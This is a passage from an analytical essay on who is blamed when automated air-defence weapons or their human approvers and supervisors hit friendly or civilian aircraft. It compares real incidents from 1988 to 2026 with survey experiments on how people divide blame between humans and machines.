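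Preparation had been poor too. The Gettysburg had operated with its strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint training period to two days. The cruiser was responsible for the group's air defence, yet it took no part in planning that night's strikes, and its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or return.

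Investigators nevertheless blamed the captain most heavily. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes their finding that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They accepted that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him and that his team could not help him regain his grasp of the situation. But they found that he had been able to understand and reduce the weaknesses in the ship's equipment and crew. They therefore judged him both by what he could see on the screen that night and by what he should have found out in the weeks before. The activator view looks for this kind of earlier failure.

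They also faulted crew members for missing warning signs, relying too much on the ship's technology and failing to challenge one another. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports the finding that people on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. It also reports that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the cruiser from firing on the second jet.

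In these cases, the finding about the admiral comes closest to blaming a supervisor for an unused veto, although he supervised a ship's crew and not a machine. The two launches came within about a minute, so if his staff first had doubts only after the first missile was in the air, he had very little time to act on them. The investigators may have meant that he should have been doubtful sooner. Their findings about what followed are better supported. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain, the officer monitoring the fight, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

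Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, also blamed himself. In approving the report, he wrote, "I failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group. The published accounts of 2003 contain no comparable admission about the Patriot criteria.

The penalties are unknown. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken action against all the operators involved but that he felt no obligation to publish the results. Several outlets reported that the captain, Justin Hodges, was "relieved" in January 2025, a word the Navy uses for both dismissals and ordinary handovers. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) reports the Navy's statement that he left on schedule and under regular circumstances, after almost two years in command. The redacted report doesn't show whether the Navy removed him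 for cause.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) is more explicit about individual responsibility for the Truman's collision than for the Gettysburg's shootdown. It says the Truman's captain was removed from command after the collision because his superiors had lost confidence in him. Its paragraph on the Gettysburg attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak challenge among the crew and poor cohesion in the strike group, and does not mention the ship's captain. News coverage named him, though TWZ notes that his name does not appear in the investigation report.

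### The cases side by side

In the table, the time is what the person had for judging the target, not the weapon's reaction time.

| Case | Configuration | Time | Whom or what the inquiry faulted | Known penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Automatic mode on Hawley's account; the British summary reads more like approval | About a minute | The Tornado's transponder (US inquiry); also Patriot criteria, rules, training and communications (British inquiry) | None |
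| F/A-18, 2003 | Probably automatic mode, with launchers on standby | Seconds | Operators at two batteries and a command centre, who misidentified the jet; unnamed soldiers, who broke launch procedures | None |
| USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 1991 | Automatic mode | A moment | The gun's reaction to chaff | None known |
| Yugiri, 1996 | The gun aimed by itself after an order to fire | Enough to delay the order | The officer who gave the order | None known |
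| Lohatla, 2007 | Disputed | Practically none | A mechanical failure | None known |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Human approval | Under four minutes | Crew members who misread correct data | None |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Human approval | Ten seconds, by an Iranian general's account | The missile unit, for the misaligned radar and for firing without permission | Prison for ten people |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Human approval, though the Aegis mode is unpublished | Enough, according to the investigators | Mainly the captain; also his crew, the strike group's staff and its admiral | Unpublished |

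In these cases, inquiries did not blame supervisors more than approvers. The only known prison sentences followed a shot that a person had decided to fire. The harshest published criticism of an American officer was also of an approver. The 2003 crews, who were the most likely to have been supervisors, received no punishment, although they were responsible for two of the eight cases, in which three airmen died.

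Something other than the configuration may explain the difference. In the American ship cases, the approver was also the captain, who answers for the whole ship and its readiness, while the soldiers at the Patriot consoles ranked much lower. Captain Hodges might have received the same criticism if Aegis had fired by itself in a mode that he had switched on. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had also followed its rules of engagement, whereas the Iranian operator had broken his. But obedience doesn't explain everything, because soldiers in the F/A-18 case broke procedures and were not disciplined either.

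Politics probably mattered as well. Iran had lied about the airliner for three days and faced angry protests at home and pressure from the countries whose citizens had died. The United States was under far less pressure to punish the crew of the Vincennes, whose victims were mostly citizens of a hostile state. Both errors involved human approval, which suggests that blame can depend more on which country holds the inquiry than on who fired.

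The supervised cases fit the worry about a responsibility gap better than the one about crumple zones. Three airmen died, the British board traced much of the first accident to choices made before the battery saw a Tornado, and nobody was publicly held responsible for those choices. This was fair enough to the supervisors, whose information in both cases came mainly from the systems that had made the mistake. It is less obviously fair to the dead airmen's families, who learned a good deal about the causes but not who had decided that such broad criteria were acceptable when many coalition aircraft were flying.

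In several cases, formal blame and damage to reputation did not go together. Rogers avoided formal blame, but his reputation suffered. Hodges was publicly criticised, and it is unclear whether he faced any other consequences. The published summaries do not name the Patriot crews of 2003, and this anonymity may have protected them better than a finding of innocence would have. A captain can't be anonymous, because anyone can look up who commands a ship. This difference in rank could easily be mistaken for a difference between approvers and supervisors.

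### What so few cases can support

Eight cases are too few to establish a rate of blame. If the Iranian court had acquitted its defendants, or the Army had disciplined one soldier over the F/A-18, the comparison between approvers and supervisors would look quite different. These errors are known because something visible happened, usually the loss of an aircraft. Near misses and wrong engagements that supervisors stopped mostly remain unknown, so the cases can't show how often a veto works.

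Some of the most important evidence is secret. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary on the F/A-18. Its commander had asked for a review before the release, but the spokeswoman did not know the outcome. Allied governments can also struggle to get information. The British Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* lists difficulty in getting technical data from the United States in a usable format among the reasons the Tornado inquiry took a year. Much of the Gettysburg report is blacked out, including the parts on accountability. Supervisors in any of the American cases may have received reprimands or lost promotions without the public learning of it.

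Militaries also investigate themselves, so an army can protect its equipment and planners by blaming the crew, or protect everyone in its ranks by blaming a faulty transponder. The Tornado case is unusually informative because two countries investigated it and published conclusions that differ in emphasis, whereas most of the other cases have only one official account.

Even the configuration can be uncertain, as it still is for the Patriots, and early reports are especially unreliable. On 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected and survived. The same day, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses". Many readers would assume this meant a missile battery, and ThePrint's *Not Patriot air defence system but Kuwaiti F/A-18* (2026)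 confirms that a Patriot was initially suspected. If a battery in automatic mode had destroyed the three friendly jets, it would have been the most important supervised error since 2003.

Within days, reports pointed to a human pilot instead. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays a Wall Street Journal account that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. If so, a person probably chose each shot. Central Command's phrase was not strictly false, because a fighter defending a country's airspace is part of its air defences, but it was misleading about who or what had fired. The Washington Examiner's *F-15 pilot shot down over Iran was downed in Kuwait month prior* (2026) still used the phrase in June.

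No final finding seems to be public. On 24 September Valduga (2026), in the Brazilian aviation report *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, wrote that the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, had counted the three jets as lost to friendly fire. Specialists who studied images of the incident thought that a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of them. Valduga wrote that the investigation was still under way and that the reasons for the misidentification had not been fully explained. Until an official account establishes who fired and why, the Kuwaiti case can't be used as evidence for either side of the comparison.

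## How people divide blame in experiments

Real accidents differ in too many ways to show how much the human's role affects who gets blamed, but researchers can keep the accident the same and change only the role. In a typical survey experiment, they write several versions of a short story, randomly assign each participant one version, and ask how much each character is to blame. If the average ratings differ between versions, the change in the story probably caused the difference.

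### A pilot, a machine and a general

Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's imaginary aircraft into a story for participants to judge. During a war, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. The pilot is an experienced human called Woods in one version and EMEX2, an AI system that can make its own decisions, in the other. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 after excluding those who rushed, failed an attention test or weren't native speakers. Participants rated responsibility from 1 to 7.

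Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong whether a human or an AI was flying. They held the human pilot much more morally responsible than the AI, by 0.89 standard deviations, which is a large gap in research of this kind. The AI's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale, although Sparrow had expected people to resist the idea that a machine could be morally responsible.

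The general's rating, by contrast, was 0.65 standard deviations higher when he had sent the AI. In the United States and Germany, his average was clearly above the midpoint only in that version, while in Japan it was above the midpoint in both. The average for pilot and general together hardly changed, so participants seem to have shifted to the general some of the responsibility they would have given a human pilot. This fits the view that the person who activates a weapon is responsible for what it does, at least as a description of what people think.

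Kneer and Christen conclude that people partly excuse humans higher up the chain of command when they work with an autonomous system, but the ratings of the general in their study show the opposite. The general who sent the AI did get a lower rating than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself, but this compares two different acts and reveals little about the effect of the machine.

The story also has no supervisor who watches the aircraft and can veto its actions. The pilot commits a deliberate crime, whereas wrong engagements in air defence are nearly always mistakes.

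*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021), a laboratory experiment, suggests that decision-makers can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than by delegating to another person. Kneer and Christen describe this as consistent with their results, but the two studies disagree about how delegating to a machine rather than a human affects people in the general's position. One possible reason is that Woods himself committed a war crime, which might leave the general with less blame. If Feier and colleagues' finding holds generally, an activator has a selfish reason to switch on the automatic mode.

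*AI in the Sky* (2019), by Bertram Malle and colleagues, reports three surveys about a dilemma in which an AI, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot must either launch a missile at a terrorist compound, risking a child's life, or cancel the strike. The surveys can show whether people judge a machine as they would judge a human facing the same choice. They can't show how people would divide blame between a machine and the person watching it, because each version has only one decision-maker. Kneer and Christen count other work by Malle among the studies in which people blamed artificial agents as much as humans, or more. Other researchers found that people judged artificial agents less harshly, and Kneer and Christen think the result depends strongly on context.

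### Backup drivers

The closest test of a supervisor's position is a study about cars. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described cars with two drivers, each of which could be a human or a machine. The primary driver steers, and the secondary driver watches and steps in if the primary driver makes a mistake.

The stories end in one of two ways. In a *missed intervention*, the primary driver keeps going towards a pedestrian, and the secondary driver fails to swerve into the next lane, where nobody would have died. In a *bad intervention*, the primary driver is on a safe course, and the secondary driver swerves and kills someone. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, both on 100-point scales. The answers to the two questions were similar, so the researchers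 combined them.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, lists the averages. The table shows those for missed interventions in the second study, which had 779 American participants.

| Who was driving | Rating of the human in the car | Rating of the car or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Human, with a machine as backup | 72.8 | 48.5 |
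| Machine, with a human as backup | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine alone | 32.6 | 75.6 |

The machine with a human backup resembles an on-the-loop weapon, and the machine alone resembles an out-of-the-loop one. Nothing in the table resembles an in-the-loop weapon, because none of the cars waits for a human's consent. When the person in the car had the job of watching, that person's rating rose from 32.6 to 70.2 and the car's fell from 75.6 to 59.5.

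When both drivers made a mistake, participants in all five studies blamed the human more than the machine, but the size of the difference varied. On a 100-point scale, it was about 17 points in each of the first two studies and under 4 in the third, where the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five. It was about 11 points in the fourth, where participants read a mock newspaper article. The fifth study repeated the fourth with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, and the difference fell to 2.6 points. This small difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and 33 of the 40 demographic groups in the sample blamed the human more. The larger differences in other studies may partly reflect who took part.

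The human's higher rating also came mostly from leniency towards the machine. In the first study, a human backup got nearly the same blame rating with a machine driver (72.7 points) as with a human driver (74.0). The machine driver got 57.2 with a human backup and about 68 with a machine backup. Elish's term "crumple zone" suggests a human who takes on blame that belongs to the system. In these ratings, the machine driver got less blame when its backup was human, but the human backup got no more blame than with a human driver.

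People who blame one party don't necessarily blame another less. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a study of civilian harm caused by algorithms, found that participants who blamed the AI system also blamed its developers more. People who blame a weapon may therefore blame its makers too.

When only one driver made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on that driver, and it made little difference whether the driver was a human or a machine. In the first study, a human backup who wrongly took over and swerved into a pedestrian got 86.9 points of blame, while the machine that had been driving correctly got 16.2. With the roles reversed, the machine got 83.9 and the human 19.3.

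### From the car to the console

A backup driver has the same kind of job as a supervisor, so the study gives some reason to expect that people will blame a supervisor for a wrong engagement, and will blame the battery and its makers less than if nobody had been at the console.

The comparison is weakest on the question that matters most here, whether the human could have prevented the harm. In every missed intervention, the backup driver could have swerved and saved the pedestrian, so the 70.2 points measure blame for not using a veto that worked. A weapon supervisor with two seconds to judge an ambiguous symbol has more formal power than a passenger in a fully automated car, but perhaps no more real power. The study can't show whether people would blame the supervisor like the backup driver or like the passenger.

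The passenger's 32.6 points don't prove that people blame the powerless. Awad and colleagues suggested in 2018 that people may see a passenger as accepting some responsibility by getting into the car. Alternatively, participants may give about a third of the scale to anyone the question mentions, since an ordinary car with no automation, or the company that made it, got 36.3 points when its human driver hit someone.

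Human backup drivers got about 13 or 14 points more blame for a bad intervention than for a missed one. If that pattern held for weapons, a supervisor who cared about his reputation would do better to let the battery fire. It may not hold, because the human was the only one at fault in the bad interventions but shared the fault in the missed ones. The interventions also differ, since a backup driver who wrongly takes over steers into someone, while a supervisor who wrongly vetoes lets a missile through.

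The car stories also have no commander. Participants can blame the human in the car or the car or company, but an automatic battery also has a person who activates it. Kneer and Christen's participants put a good deal of responsibility on a general who sent a machine, so in a story about a ship, participants might shift some of the backup driver's share of the blame to the captain.

### Soldiers, drone operators and recent work

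Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, came closest to directly comparing weapons with different human roles. In three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public, they varied the level of human-machine autonomy and measured how much participants blamed drone operators when a mistake killed civilians. But the operator of a more autonomous drone makes fewer decisions and may also be less able to stop a strike, so a difference in blame between levels of autonomy would not by itself show which of these mattered to participants.

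No published experiment seems to have compared in-the-loop, on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons while separately varying how much time the human had.

Military participants are rare as well. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. The study examined whether an AI's moral behavior affected the cadets' decisions and their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their effects. The cadets acted as approvers, and the study concerned how they experienced that role, not whom they would blame for a wrong shot. Officers' ratings of other people's errors would be more useful for predicting discipline, since officers impose it.

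*Don't blame me* (2026) comes closer to the problem of the unusable veto. Participants oversaw simulated drone flights under time pressure, with an AI that removed the most unsuitable options. They gave one kind of response in only 44 of 2,800 decisions. The paper's likely explanation is that this response was a "pseudo-choice" that could not resolve the situation. A veto that expires before the supervisor can understand the screen is also a pseudo-choice. The paper takes the moral position that if an AI left the overseer only one suitable and one unsuitable option, oversight would be ineffective and it would be unreasonable to hold the human morally responsible. The participants acted as overseers, who may easily recognize a useless option, but people who read about an accident afterwards may not. The task also had no real consequences, as the paper acknowledges.

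Other surveys measure support for autonomous weapons rather than blame. Someone can support a weapon because it rarely errs and still want to punish the operator when it does. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports that Americans' attitudes depend significantly on whether they think these weapons make more errors than human-operated ones. In February 2026 Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* described an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, in which information about targeting risks affected support similarly in all four countries. This is mild evidence that findings about Americans apply elsewhere.

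### Ratings and punishments

These studies show how readily people blame someone after reading a short account of a harm. Awad and colleagues think this could matter in court, because American juries might be lenient with carmakers when a human also made a mistake. They acknowledge that real reactions depend on emotional details in the news, opinion pieces and what community leaders say. They argue that how people rate others' conduct may carry over to real events better than how they predict their own, which seems reasonable for public opinion.

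Generalizing from these experiments is less reasonable for courts, which hear evidence and apply a legal standard, and for commanders, who may want to protect their crews. A participant who gives a supervisor 70 out of 100 points of blame has not decided that the supervisor deserves a conviction.

The experiments only partly support the claim that formal power draws blame even when nobody could have used it. People blame a human far more when his job includes stepping in, but the experiments have not shown that this holds when stepping in was impossible. Drivers who had made no mistake received low ratings, around 20 points, which gives some reason to doubt that it does, provided that people count a supervisor who ran out of time as having made no mistake.

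An experiment could test this with the airliner near the airfield. Some participants would read that the supervisor had a minute to stop the shot, others that he had two seconds, and others only that he had the power to stop it, as an early news report might say. If the supervisor with two seconds got nearly as much blame as the one with a minute, people would be blaming him for his formal power alone. If he got much less, but the supervisor whose time wasn't given got as much as the one with a minute, people would be blaming the latter because they didn't know he had only two seconds, and a military could protect him by publishing that fact early.
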